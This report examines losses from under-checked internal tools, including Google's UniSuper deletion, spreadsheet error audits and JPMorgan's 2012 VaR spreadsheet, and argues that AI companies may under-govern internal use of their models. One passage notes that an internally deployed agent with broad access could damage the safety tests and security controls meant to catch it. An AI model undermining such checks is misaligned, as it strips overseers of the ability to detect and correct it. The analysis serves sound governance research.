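# Losses from internal-use tools, and whether AI companies under-govern their own use of advanced models

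## What internal tools are and who checks them

An internal-use tool is a program, spreadsheet, script or model that an organisation uses in its own work and does not supply to customers. Bank analysts value trades in spreadsheets they wrote themselves, engineers at cloud companies repair servers with their own scripts, and AI companies write code and run experiments with models they have not released. Organisations often check such tools less than they check the products they sell. This usually does little harm, but some internal tools have cost their owners hundreds of millions of dollars, and a few have hurt people who did not know the tools existed.

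Google Cloud rents out "private clouds", blocks of computing capacity set aside for one customer. When a customer asks to delete one, Google sends a notice before deleting it. In early 2023, Google's operators used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and left one field blank. The system applied a default that nobody knew about, a fixed term of one year, and deleted the private cloud when the year was up. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), no notice went out because the deletion came from the blank field in the internal tool, not from a customer request.

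Far more people were in a position to notice a fault in the product than in the tool:

- For the deletion feature that customers use: the customer who gets the notice, every other customer who tries the feature, the support staff who take complaints, outside researchers, journalists, and competitors with a reason to publicise the problem.
- For the internal tool: the operators who fill in the form, the engineers who maintain it, and any colleague who reviews their work.

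UniSuper could see that its servers were running but could not see the form. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) list much the same outside observers for AI systems (users, researchers, the media, and competitors) and point out that none of them can observe a system used only inside a company.

### Internal, outsized, under-governed

US accounting rules separate software by whether a company sells it. The accounting firm KPMG describes external-use software as software to be sold or licensed, and Lugo, in *FASB Unveils New Rules Streamlining Internal Software Accounting for Modern Development Methods*, reports a September 2025 update to the rules for software that companies build for their own use. Accountants use this distinction to record costs, but it also works for questions about checking, as long as "internal" refers only to who operates a tool. An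 internal tool can still harm people outside the company. Google's tool, for example, was internal but acted on a customer's servers.

An outsized loss is one far larger than the tool's cost, or the importance its owners gave it, would suggest. A $20 million loss is outsized if it comes from a spreadsheet that an analyst built in two weeks, but hardly so if it comes from a trading platform that cost a bank $500 million. How important the owners thought a tool was is harder to establish than its cost, because people tend to say a tool was important once it has caused a disaster. Better evidence is whether the owners had already given it a budget, a maintainer or a place on a list of critical systems.

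Scrutiny means checking by anyone other than the tool's maker, such as a reviewer, tester, customer, auditor or regulator. Colleagues' reviews count, so a company can in principle give its tools plenty of scrutiny without involving outsiders.

A tool is under-governed if it gets less independent checking than its possible harm warrants. Little checking is often enough, as with a macro that formats the office rota. *Testing for Reliability*, from Google's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), similarly ties how much testing a system needs to how reliable it has to be. Showing that internal tools are under-governed therefore requires both evidence that they get little scrutiny and an estimate of the harm they could cause. The estimate is usually more difficult.

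### AI companies and the models they run themselves

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general AI models. Such a model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on huge amounts of data rather than from instructions that somebody wrote, as in an ordinary program. As a result, reading a model's billions of learned numbers reveals very little about what it will do, whereas a reviewer can check a spreadsheet by reading its formulas.

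Companies rely heavily on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might measure ability by giving the model a hundred broken programs and counting how many it repairs. They might measure tendency by leaving a password where the model will come across it and recording whether the model uses it.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to carry out tasks over many steps. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds no widely accepted definition of the term, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that agents pursue goals "with little to no human oversight", which is true of only some agents. The tools are the important part for questions of loss, because an agent's mistake may be a command it has already run rather than just a bad paragraph from a chatbot. Partly for this reason, developers often run agents in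 a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it. They might, for example, cut off the agent's internet access or limit which files it can open.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model for real work inside the company that developed it, whether or not the public can also use the model. Pistillo uses the term similarly in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), for any case where a provider makes its own model available internally.

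*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) is stricter, limiting internal deployment to systems available only to the organisation that developed them. Kwon and Casper do the same. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) think this leaves out too much. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, they count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape its research, development or operations, even if the public can use the model too. These tasks include AI research, generating training data, running evaluations, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle position, covering unreleased models and public ones that the company runs internally with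 extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

Suppose a company's engineers use a model that is already on sale to write code for training its successor. Charnock and colleagues would call this internal deployment, but Stix and colleagues would not. For Delaney and colleagues, the answer would depend on whether the model had more access than a customer's copy, which it almost certainly did if it was working in the company's own codebase.

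The wide definition seems better suited to questions about scrutiny. Under the strict one, a model stops being internally deployed on the day it goes on sale, even though its access to the company's servers hasn't changed. Outsiders can begin testing the model once it is on sale, so Charnock and colleagues use a separate term, "unreleased models", for those that only the developer can use. They accept that the abilities of such models may be especially hard to assess.

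When a company uses a model that it also sells to the public, the internal tool is the company's in-house setup. This includes the model's permissions, its connections to private code and its instructions, which the company does not supply to customers. Kwon and Casper note that companies also often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Two systems built on the same model can therefore carry quite different risks.

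### The argument in five steps

The case for worrying about all this draws on the older record of spreadsheets and scripts. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Internal-use tools get less scrutiny than products.
2. Faults in them therefore last longer before anyone finds them.
3. Internal-use tools often hold privileged positions, so their faults cost more.
4. AI companies' use of their own models shares these features.
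5. So that use is probably under-governed.

Internal tools tend to get less scrutiny than products, but there are exceptions. Companies have commercial reasons to check what they sell, and Stix and colleagues argue that two of these, reputation and usefulness to customers, are weaker for AI systems used only inside the company. Still, some internal tools are treated nearly like products. *Software Engineering in SRE*, another chapter of Google's reliability book, describes tools that Google's engineers build for colleagues as full engineering projects, with a roadmap and internal customers, and distinguishes them from "quick hacks". The claim that internal tools get less scrutiny is most plausible for quick hacks, and for tools that began that way and became important without anyone deciding that they should.

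Whether less scrutiny makes faults last longer depends on the fault. If a script crashes, the person running it knows at once and will fix it with or without an auditor, but a formula that returns a believable wrong number can go unnoticed for years. Google's blank field was similarly hard to notice, since the private cloud worked normally until it vanished. Faults can also last longer in tools with few users, because six colleagues won't try almost every strange input, as a million customers would between them. Stix and colleagues expect AI companies to find many safety problems in their internal systems "only after encountering failures", because nobody has assessed those systems thoroughly in advance. They describe this part of their analysis as speculative.

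A privileged position can mean technical access, such as the ability to change live systems or move money. Engineers often build internal tools to skip the confirmations and limits that slow customers down. A spreadsheet usually has no such access, but its position is privileged because people act on its numbers.

For a fault that does steady damage, the loss is roughly the damage per day multiplied by the number of days the fault stays in place. The second and third premises are, in effect, that faults in internal tools tend to last longer and do more damage per day. The total loss also depends on the number of faults, which neither premise covers. Internal tools may well be simpler than products and so have fewer faults. If they had a fifth as many and each caused five times the loss, the total would be the same.

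AI companies' own models fit the pattern well when it comes to access. Kwon and Casper observe that a customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, while an internal research system might read the company's private code, write to its experimental code and launch training runs. Delaney and colleagues add that internal models, and the employees who use them, often have access to security controls and to the systems that test models for safety. Unlike a spreadsheet, an agent with that access could damage the checks that the company relies on to catch it.

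There is less evidence about scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and safeguard most advanced models, especially those used internally. This is good evidence that outside scrutiny is weak, but it doesn't show how much checking companies do themselves. Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies would apply minimal scrutiny to internal systems, but in April 2025 they knew of no public evidence either way. Outsiders have since seen a little more. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, access to their most capable internal models for the first risk assessment to span several companies.

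Outside scrutiny could also shrink. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. One interviewee called internal-only deployment "a big risk factor, because there's just less information". The expectations of 20 people are weak evidence, and interviewees also named pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

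The conclusion is only probable because it rests on an analogy. The argument would fail if the companies' own reviewers already did a lot of independent checking, or if a model working inside a company could not do much harm. Delaney and colleagues think such a model could do a lot of harm, since companies typically use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release, and more capable models have more potential for harm.

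### What would show that internal tools are dangerous

Evidence that internal tools have caused large losses does not show that they cause more loss than comparable products. That claim would need very different evidence.

A few good cases are enough to show that internal tools have caused large losses. Each case needs a reliable figure for the loss, such as one from a regulator's order or the company's accounts, proof that the tool was for internal use, and an explanation of how its fault led to the loss. The explanation is usually the weakest part, because large losses tend to have several causes. A company with a faulty spreadsheet, for example, may also have made a bad bet that would have lost money anyway.

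Comparing internal tools with products would require matching those with similar function and access, recording how often each failed over the same years, including failures that cost almost nothing, and adding up the losses. Famous cases are no substitute, because they became famous for the size of their losses. Public reporting also creates a bias in the other direction, since a company can keep quiet about an internal failure that hurts only itself, while customers complain publicly about a broken product. It is hard to say which bias is larger. Google Cloud wrote that nothing like the UniSuper deletion had happened there before and that it was "not a systemic issue". That may be right, but one failure in an unknown number of uses does not give a failure rate that either Google or its critics could cite. The data on AI are no better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,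 systematic figures on how common and how severe the harms are remain limited for most risks.

The conclusion about AI companies does not strictly depend on that count, because a company can under-govern an internal tool even if its products are worse. But the argument's premises include the claim that faults in internal tools last longer and cost more than faults in products. If a count showed that internal tools were no worse than products, the record of spreadsheets and scripts would support the argument much less.

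It also matters whether weak scrutiny caused a loss. Showing this requires identifying an independent check that the organisation skipped or did badly, and giving reasons to think the check would have caught the fault. In UniSuper's case, Google says its operators followed the internal control protocols, and nobody at the time knew about the one-year default, so a second operator reviewing the form might well have approved it. But a notice to UniSuper, like those Google sent before deletions that customers had requested, would very likely have been enough to catch the fault.

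## What audits of working spreadsheets have found

A single case like UniSuper's cannot give a failure rate. Spreadsheets are a better place to look for one, because organisations write them in huge numbers and researchers have audited working ones since the 1980s, usually by having an outsider go through the formulas. The audits have found many errors, but the best-known result, that about nine in ten spreadsheets contain errors, comes from a small and unusual sample and does not show how many of the errors mattered.

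### Where "nine in ten" comes from

The news site Phys.org ran the headline *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024). The study, *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023), is a literature review and involved no spreadsheet audits. The 94% appears in one sentence of its introduction, which cites papers from 2007 and 2009 and refers to "faults", not critical errors. In training slides for accountants, Partington and Tennent (2024) put the figure at "as many as 90%" and credited Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, who has compiled spreadsheet studies since the 1990s.

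Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) lists seven audits of 367 working spreadsheets, of which 24% had errors. Most of the 367 came from a 1992 study of British tax returns, whose auditor counted only errors large enough to justify a demand for more tax and found them in 11% of 273 spreadsheets. Panko gave more weight to the four audits from 1997 onwards, which used better methods and found errors in 91% of 54 spreadsheets. As Panko added newer audits, this figure rose to 94% of 88 spreadsheets, with errors in 5.2% of cells.

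*A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) examined each of the studies behind those 88 spreadsheets. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most gave little or no definition of an error. Thirty of the spreadsheets were draft financing models reviewed by the consultancy Mercer. Mercer's reviewers raised "issues" with 6.9% of the distinct formulas on first reading, and the developers then revised each model six times on average. The 6.9% therefore describes drafts before review, and these models made up 70% of the sample behind the 5.2% average. Without them, the average falls to about 1.3% of cells, based on only 13 spreadsheets.

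The nine-in-ten figure is better supported. Excluding the Mercer models, about 91% of the remaining 58 spreadsheets had errors, and not all of these were trivial. Of the 58, 45 came from two accounting firms, and Panko notes that Coopers & Lybrand counted only spreadsheets that were off by at least 5%, while KPMG counted only "major errors". Other auditors used much looser definitions. In *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008), the auditors recorded errors in 3.03% of the filled cells of three company workbooks, but most were risky practices that might produce a wrong number after a later change. According to Powell and colleagues, only 241 of the 1,832 error cells contained quantitative errors.

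The claim is probably about right for large financial models that someone thought worth auditing. It is a poor guide to spreadsheets in general, because nobody would pay to audit most of them.

### How small error rates add up

Large spreadsheets are especially likely to contain an error because they have more formulas that could be wrong. Suppose that each distinct formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, independent of the others. A spreadsheet with 100 distinct formulas then has a 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, chance of containing at least one error, and a spreadsheet with 200 has an 87% chance. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives the general formula for this chance as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the proportion of distinct formulas that are wrong and n is the number of distinct formulas in the spreadsheet.

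| Share of distinct formulas that are wrong | 25 formulas | 100 formulas | 200 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.3% | 7% | 26% | 45% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | 87% |
| 4% | 64% | 98% | over 99% |

The Mercer models averaged 2,182 distinct formulas. At that size, even one error per thousand formulas would put an error in 89% of models.

The rule uses distinct formulas because an author who writes a formula once and drags it down 500 rows has roughly one chance to get it wrong, not 500. Copying therefore leads to fewer errors, but each one affects more cells. In an audit of 50 working spreadsheets, each error affected about ten cells on average, according to *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009). Copying can also introduce errors, for example when a reference that should stay fixed shifts to the next row.

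Errors are not really independent either, because some authors are more careless or rushed than others. If half of all authors made no mistakes and the other half got 2% of their formulas wrong, the average error rate would still be 1%, but only 43% of 100-formula sheets would contain an error. When errors cluster like this, the same number of errors is spread over fewer spreadsheets, so each affected spreadsheet has more of them on average.

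### How much the errors mattered

In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), the same three researchers measured how much errors changed results. They recruited five volunteers from each of five organisations: two consulting companies, a large financial firm, a manufacturer and a college. Each volunteer provided one spreadsheet. Two researchers audited it independently, pooled their findings, and discussed every suspicious cell with its author. They then corrected each confirmed error and recorded how much the most important affected figure changed.

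The researchers raised 381 issues, and the discussions left 117 confirmed errors. (So more than two-thirds of what the auditors flagged was not an error, which is another reason to distrust the Mercer figure.) The effects of the 117 varied enormously:

- 47 had no effect, often because the wrong cell and the right one happened to hold the same value.
- 12 changed a percentage, by 22% on average.
- 24 changed an amount by less than $10,000.
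- 34 changed an amount by $10,000 or more, the largest by about $110 million.

Sixteen of the 25 spreadsheets (64%) had at least one error, and 11 (44%) had an error that changed a number. In six, the worst error changed a figure by more than $10 million. These amounts are changes in cell values, not losses. Some of the cells didn't feed into anything still in use, and few authors thought the errors made their spreadsheet useless. Powell and colleagues tentatively concluded that "devastating errors are rare".

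Panko's evidence on this point is thin. Two professional spreadsheet auditors each told Panko that about 5% of spreadsheets contain "show stopper" errors, but *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), which reports those interviews, includes the caveat that "we lack hard data". Even a rate well below 5% would leave a big organisation with many such spreadsheets. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, cites a census that found 65,806 spreadsheets on the departmental servers of two organisations.

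The errors were heavily clustered. Two of the 25 workbooks, both from the same organisation, contained 66 of the 117 errors. If the errors had been spread at random, we would expect fewer than one workbook to have none, but nine had none. One of the consulting companies had no errors in any of its five workbooks. Differences in workbook size explain some of this clustering, but probably not all of it.

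Spreadsheets didn't seem to be better made when more depended on them. One of the best scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where a mistake would at worst have put someone on too many shifts. A financial firm's spreadsheets for calculating tax liabilities in the billions were "astonishingly complex" and error-prone. Most of the people who built the spreadsheets did no testing as such. Powell and colleagues did not measure risk, so the lack of a link between quality and stakes is only an impression, but it is what we would expect if organisations under-governed their most important spreadsheets.

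### The Enron files

The volunteers in Powell's study chose which spreadsheets to hand over, and his team had asked for ones that their creators understood well. Employees of Enron, the US energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, did not choose which spreadsheets to share, because their emails became public during the legal investigation. *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails* (Hermans and Murphy-Hill, 2014) describes 15,770 readable spreadsheets extracted from these emails. The 9,120 that contained formulas had an average of 2,223 formulas each, of which only 100 were distinct.

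Of those 9,120 files, 24% displayed at least one Excel error value, such as the "#DIV/0!" that appears when a formula divides by zero. The share with wrong results could be higher or lower, because "#DIV/0!" may just mean that someone has yet to enter the data, and a formula that adds up the wrong column displays an ordinary number. Hermans and Murphy-Hill say they could not count the real errors because nobody knows what each formula was meant to do.

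For *Finding Errors in the Enron Spreadsheet Corpus*, Schmitz and Jannach (2016) searched for successive versions of the same file in which someone had changed a few formulas, and used the emails and comments to work out why. They found 28 clear cases of formulas that had produced wrong numbers. One spreadsheet author had multiplied by cell D4 instead of D10, and corrected it after a colleague pointed out the mistake. Another had forgotten to multiply a column by the gas price. These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the method mostly finds errors that someone at Enron had already noticed.

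### Spreadsheets and professional code

Amateurs writing spreadsheets seem to make mistakes about as often as professional programmers do. Panko reports that inspectors found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code in four large collections of industry data. In 14 laboratory experiments, 967 people working alone got 3.9% of spreadsheet cells wrong. In one experiment Panko describes, business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development experience did not do significantly better than novices.

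After writing code, software developers spent about a third of their effort on formal testing, according to Panko's 2000 paper, and this left errors in 0.1% to 0.3% of lines. In their audit of 50 working spreadsheets, Powell and colleagues found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, roughly three to eighteen times the software rate. The comparison is rough because a line of code is not equivalent to a cell and the software figure dates from 1992. The spreadsheet figure may also be too low. The auditors spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each file, and *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) raises the possibility that they missed errors.

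These audits are decent evidence that faults survive where people don't check for them. They are weaker evidence about internal tools in general, because spreadsheets are rarely tested, while companies do test some of the other software they write for themselves. Testing seems to matter more than whether a tool is internal.

A second person checking a spreadsheet is likely to miss many of its errors. In nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, people inspecting a spreadsheet found 60% of the errors on average. In one study that Panko cites, experienced developers looked for 14 errors; fewer than one in ten caught the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. Things the spreadsheet's author has left out are particularly hard to spot.

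Groups find more spreadsheet errors than individuals do. In an experiment that Powell and colleagues describe, individuals found a third of the errors and groups found two-thirds. Teams of programmers who go through code line by line find around 80% of the errors in it, according to Panko. Groups are also less likely to make errors when they build a spreadsheet. In one experiment Panko lists, 86% of students working alone produced a spreadsheet with an error, compared with 27% of groups of three.

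For the sheet with 100 distinct formulas and a 1% error rate, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would cut the chance that it contains an error from 63% to 33%. A team that catches 80% would cut it to 18%. Review is clearly worth having, but a reviewed spreadsheet can easily still be wrong.

People who build spreadsheets may not see the need to check them. Panko and a colleague asked students how likely it was that they had made an error in a spreadsheet they had just built. The median guess was 10%, but 86% had made one. When the researchers told the class that 14% had got everything right and asked who thought they were in that group, well over half raised their hands. In the audit of 25 spreadsheets, by contrast, many of the professionals were unsurprised by their errors, and some already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but thought the answer was close enough. Overconfidence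 and tolerance of errors both lead to less checking, but only overconfidence is a mistake about the facts. Powell and colleagues point out that whether the professionals were right to be relaxed is a separate question.

### Spreadsheets written with AI

Language models now write formulas too. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) presents a method of training a model to turn plain-language requests into formulas. The researchers checked 900 of the model's formulas by hand and found errors in 8.0% of those with one or two functions, 5.7% of those with three or four, and 15.7% of those with five or more. All three rates are higher than the 3.9% for people in the laboratory, but that figure is for finished spreadsheets. It may be fairer to compare them with error rates for formulas as people first enter them, before correcting their mistakes. In three experiments that Powell and colleagues cite, 11% to 21% of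 cells were wrong at that stage.

AI is less reliable on whole jobs. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests models on business tasks such as building a financial model or debugging an existing one. In June 2026, the best model scored 34.89%, and diagnosing and correcting errors were among the weak points. Newer models probably do better, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a model can act as the missing reviewer.

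Neither study covers spreadsheets that a company was using. AI could reduce the number of errors if people check AI-written formulas as carefully as they would a stranger's, but it will mainly produce unreviewed spreadsheets faster if they check them as lightly as the people who built the audited spreadsheets checked their own.

### Why "horror stories" cannot give a rate

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group keeps a public list of spreadsheet "horror stories". The examples that Powell and colleagues pick out include a school that lost £30,000 because someone had entered numbers as text, and wrong cell references that understated the benefits of a telecoms reform by $50 million.

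The list can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it provides neither a count of all failures nor a count of the spreadsheets that could have failed. A failure gets on the list only if someone notices the error, traces it to a spreadsheet and makes it public. Large losses are much more likely to meet these conditions, so the average loss on the list will be far higher than the average loss from a spreadsheet error. Errors that nobody discovers are missing, however much they cost. Hermans and Murphy-Hill say that fear of ending up on the list is one reason firms refuse to share their spreadsheets with researchers.

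The list may also overstate how often spreadsheets were to blame, because a wrong formula is easier to explain than a bad decision. Only a detailed investigation can distinguish the two causes, so a few well-documented cases, such as JPMorgan's risk spreadsheet of 2012 and two British government spreadsheets, are better evidence than dozens of one-line entries.

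## The spreadsheet behind JPMorgan's risk figures in 2012

JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives traded by a small team in London. The team tripled its positions in the first quarter of that year. For most of that time, the bank measured their risk with a new set of spreadsheets that produced a figure roughly half that of the old model, and one of the spreadsheets contained a wrong formula. The loss and the error are both well documented, but people still disagree about how much the error contributed to the loss.

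Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. A task force of JPMorgan managers published its report in January 2013. In March, a Senate subcommittee published its own report and many of the bank's internal emails, which are in the hearing record, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013). The bank had an interest in what its task force concluded. *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (Gandel, 2013) points out that the task force described its views on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as consistent with the conclusions Dimon had already reached. A board committee reviewed the events with its own lawyers and agreed with the substance of the report, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013). Both reviews were the bank's own, so the emails are better evidence where they cover the same events.

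### The trades and the loss

The team belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which mainly invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also traded credit default swaps, partly to offset the risk that JPMorgan's borrowers would not repay. Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014) compare these contracts to insurance in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a named borrower defaults. Traders measure the contracts by the sum insured, called the notional amount, so a contract that costs $5 million a year and protects a $100 million bond counts as $100 million.

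In December 2011, senior managers told the CIO to shrink this portfolio so that the bank would need less capital to back it. They also wanted to keep trading costs down and still have a chance of profiting from unexpected bankruptcies. The head trader, Bruno Iksil, suggested buying more protection on risky companies and paying for some of it by selling protection on safer ones. These trades increased the portfolio's net notional amount (the difference between protection bought and protection sold) from $51 billion at the end of December to $157 billion at the end of March.

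The protection the team had bought then lost value faster than the protection it had sold. Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, stopped the trading on 23 March. By 13 April, when Dimon called the affair a "tempest in a teapot", the strategy had lost over $1 billion. The bank lost the rest while exiting the positions, because other investors knew what it held and traded against it.

The traders had also been hiding losses by valuing their positions at the more favorable end of the range of market quotes. The bank later had to cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million.

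Five regulators imposed penalties in the autumn of 2013, which Zeissler and colleagues add up to $1.02 billion:

- $300 million from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the CIO's main regulator
- £137.6 million, or about $220 million, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority
- $200 million from the Federal Reserve
- $200 million from the Securities and Exchange Commission
- $100 million from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission

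JPMorgan fired Iksil and two managers, and the board halved Dimon's pay to $11.5 million. US prosecutors charged one of the managers and a junior trader, but dropped the charges in 2017.

### Value at risk and the breached limit

Value at risk, or VaR, estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, leaving aside the very worst outcomes. Suppose a team works out what its current holdings would have gained or lost on each of the last 100 trading days. On the five worst days, it would have lost $40 million, $25 million, $18 million, $14 million and $11 million, and on the sixth worst, $10 million. Its one-day VaR at 95% confidence is $10 million, because it would have lost no more than that on 95 of the 100 days. The VaR would still be $10 million if the worst loss had been $400 million.

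JPMorgan used VaR at 95% confidence and set limits on it, including $125 million for the whole bank and a lower limit for the CIO. In January 2012, the CIO exceeded its own limit for four days in a row and pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit. Staff asked Dimon to approve a one-off exception, and according to the Senate record he replied, "I approve." Staff also mentioned in the request that a new model would soon cut the CIO's VaR by 44%, to $57 million. The CIO could therefore get back under its limit without selling anything.

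Later that month, a CIO email predicted final approval of the model on Monday 30 January and added, "Limit issues should therefore cease beginning from Monday." The bank applied the new model to the previous Friday's figures, and its total VaR dropped by $53 million in a day, from $36 million over the limit to $17 million under it.

| Value at risk | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| CIO, forecast using 18 January positions | about $102 million | $57 million |
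| CIO, staff estimate in late January | over $115 million | about $76 million |
| Whole bank, 26 January (old) and 27 January (new) | $161 million | $108 million |
| CIO, first quarter as reported and restated | $129 million | $67 million |

The first three rows come from the bank's emails. (The $102 million is calculated from a 44% cut to $57 million.) The last row shows the figure JPMorgan first published for the quarter and the one it substituted in May, after going back to the old model. The *Financial Times* reported the change, and Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It's Time to Kill VaR* (2012) quotes the report.

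Replacing the old model would have been reasonable if it had been overstating the risk. According to one email, the new method was the same one that JPMorgan's investment bank used, and according to another, it explained recent changes in VaR much better. But the CIO was replacing the model during a breach, and the people asking for the change were the ones whose trading the limit restricted.

### How the model worked and who approved it

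The CIO had built the model itself in 2011, using a series of Excel spreadsheets. Staff had to complete them by hand, copying data from one and pasting it into the next, according to the task force report, as quoted by the consulting firm Calleam. They had to repeat this for each new VaR figure, and each time they could paste in the wrong day's prices or miss a row. The process might have been fine for trying out an idea, but the bank was about to use it for the official risk figures of a portfolio worth tens of billions of dollars.

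JPMorgan's Model Review Group, whose job was to check models, looked at this one in January, nine months after US regulators issued guidance on how banks should review models. Meanwhile, an email within the CIO urged staff to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation" and on a second group of quantitative analysts.

The reviewers noted in their draft that the VaR calculation ran on spreadsheets "using a manual process" and was therefore "error prone". They told the CIO to re-examine the quality of its data, look for other sources, and verify the data on days when dealers' valuations differed a lot from the investment bank's. But in the same exchange, they also told it to go ahead with the model.

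So the CIO started using the model before anyone had dealt with its known problems. In April, staff found that a fault in the market data had made the reported VaR about $10 million too low for five business days. The data fault was separate from the formula error, but it was the kind of problem the reviewers had warned about.

### Dividing by the sum

To estimate a market's volatility, a model uses past changes in rates, measured in proportion to the rates themselves. One way to calculate a proportional change is to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide by the average of the two. The task force found that the spreadsheet divided by their sum instead.

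For a rate that rises from 2.0 to 2.2, the two calculations are:

- Correct: (2.2 − 2.0) ÷ 2.1 = 9.5%
- In the spreadsheet: (2.2 − 2.0) ÷ 4.2 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the mistake halved every change that went through the formula, and measured volatility was half what it should have been. If a portfolio loses $1 million for each 1% rise in the rate, the model would record a $9.5 million loss as $4.8 million. Halving every past loss in this way also halves the VaR.

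The formula error may not explain the whole gap between the two models, even though $67 million is about half of $129 million. The bank got the $129 million by going back to the old model rather than correcting the new one, and the two models differed in other ways. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) makes the narrower claim that the error lowered VaR.

A volatility of 4.8% is believable, and it rises and falls with the market as it should. But someone could easily find the error by working out one example by hand, or by reading the formula knowing what it is meant to do.

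The bank could also have compared each day's VaR with the team's actual gain or loss, which banks call backtesting. If daily results follow a bell curve, losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR on 5% of days, but they would exceed a VaR half that size on about 21% of days, or about 13 days a quarter instead of 3. But this check only works if results are reported honestly, and the traders' were not. On 20 March, the team reported a loss of $275 million for the year so far, while an email about the same figures mentioned a "lag" of another $600 million to $800 million.

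It probably also mattered that the error made the risk look smaller, which suited the CIO. The CIO used the halved figure for months, but it immediately challenged a different risk measure that had risen. In March, another group at the bank sent it estimates of what the portfolio could lose in an extremely bad year, which were two or three times higher than before. Someone in the CIO wrote that "they look like garbage as far as I can tell", and staff objected that the estimate, roughly $6 billion, was far above their own, which was under $2 billion. The eventual loss was $6.2 billion, though the match may be partly luck.

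### How much the spreadsheet mattered

The losses came from the traders' positions, so the spreadsheet could have contributed only by letting the traders build up or keep positions they would otherwise have had to cut. *JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate*, from the trade publication Risk.net, reported that experts were already split in May 2012 over whether VaR had contributed to the losses.

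The argument that the new risk model mattered rests mostly on timing. The model ended a breach of the bank's VaR limit just as the team was starting its biggest expansion. Under the old model, the CIO's VaR for the quarter was $129 million, more than the $125 million limit for the entire bank. Without the change, the breach would probably have continued through February and March, and Dimon would have had to keep approving exceptions or order the team to cut its positions. David Hendler, an analyst quoted in Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012), thought the change might have "allowed or encouraged" the traders to take bigger positions. Bloomberg went further and wrote that a formula understating the risks had "fueled" the loss, in a story that the advocacy group Better Markets reposted as *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*.

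There is also some evidence that breaching a limit could make the CIO stop trading. Zeissler and colleagues write that its managers did take one measure seriously, which was how much the portfolio's value would change if the cost of all credit protection rose by a tenth. The team went over that limit on 22 March. Drew found out the next day and halted trading.

But the team was already taking large risks under the old model. The portfolio's net notional amount grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, before the new spreadsheets were in use. When VaR exceeded its limit in January, the bank granted an exception and adopted a new model instead of reducing its positions. The CIO was also over a different limit on its exposure to credit markets from mid-January. When staff raised that breach in February, one person replied, "I have no memory of this limit."

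The traders could also see without VaR that they were in trouble. In January, they were already writing that the strategy did not seem to be working and that the size of the positions was becoming "scary". Even a correct VaR would have given little idea of how large the losses could get. On 10 April, the team's emails gave two figures for that day's loss, $5.7 million and $394.7 million. The larger one may include earlier losses that the traders had not reported, but it is three times even the old model's VaR. Naked Capitalism argues that statistical measures are a poor fit for this kind of risk, and that banks should use several of them along with judgement.

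The disagreement is about what Dimon and Drew would have done about a breach that lasted for weeks. The bank-wide VaR limit would have been harder to ignore than the credit exposure limit, which few people remembered, because Dimon personally had to approve any breach of the VaR limit and the bank published its VaR each quarter. It seems more likely than not that the old model would have forced an argument about the positions in February, and that they would have ended up somewhat smaller. That would make the spreadsheet a contributing cause of some of the loss, perhaps a substantial part, but nobody can reliably estimate how much. Lists of spreadsheet disasters that attribute the whole $6.2 billion loss to an Excel error are wrong.

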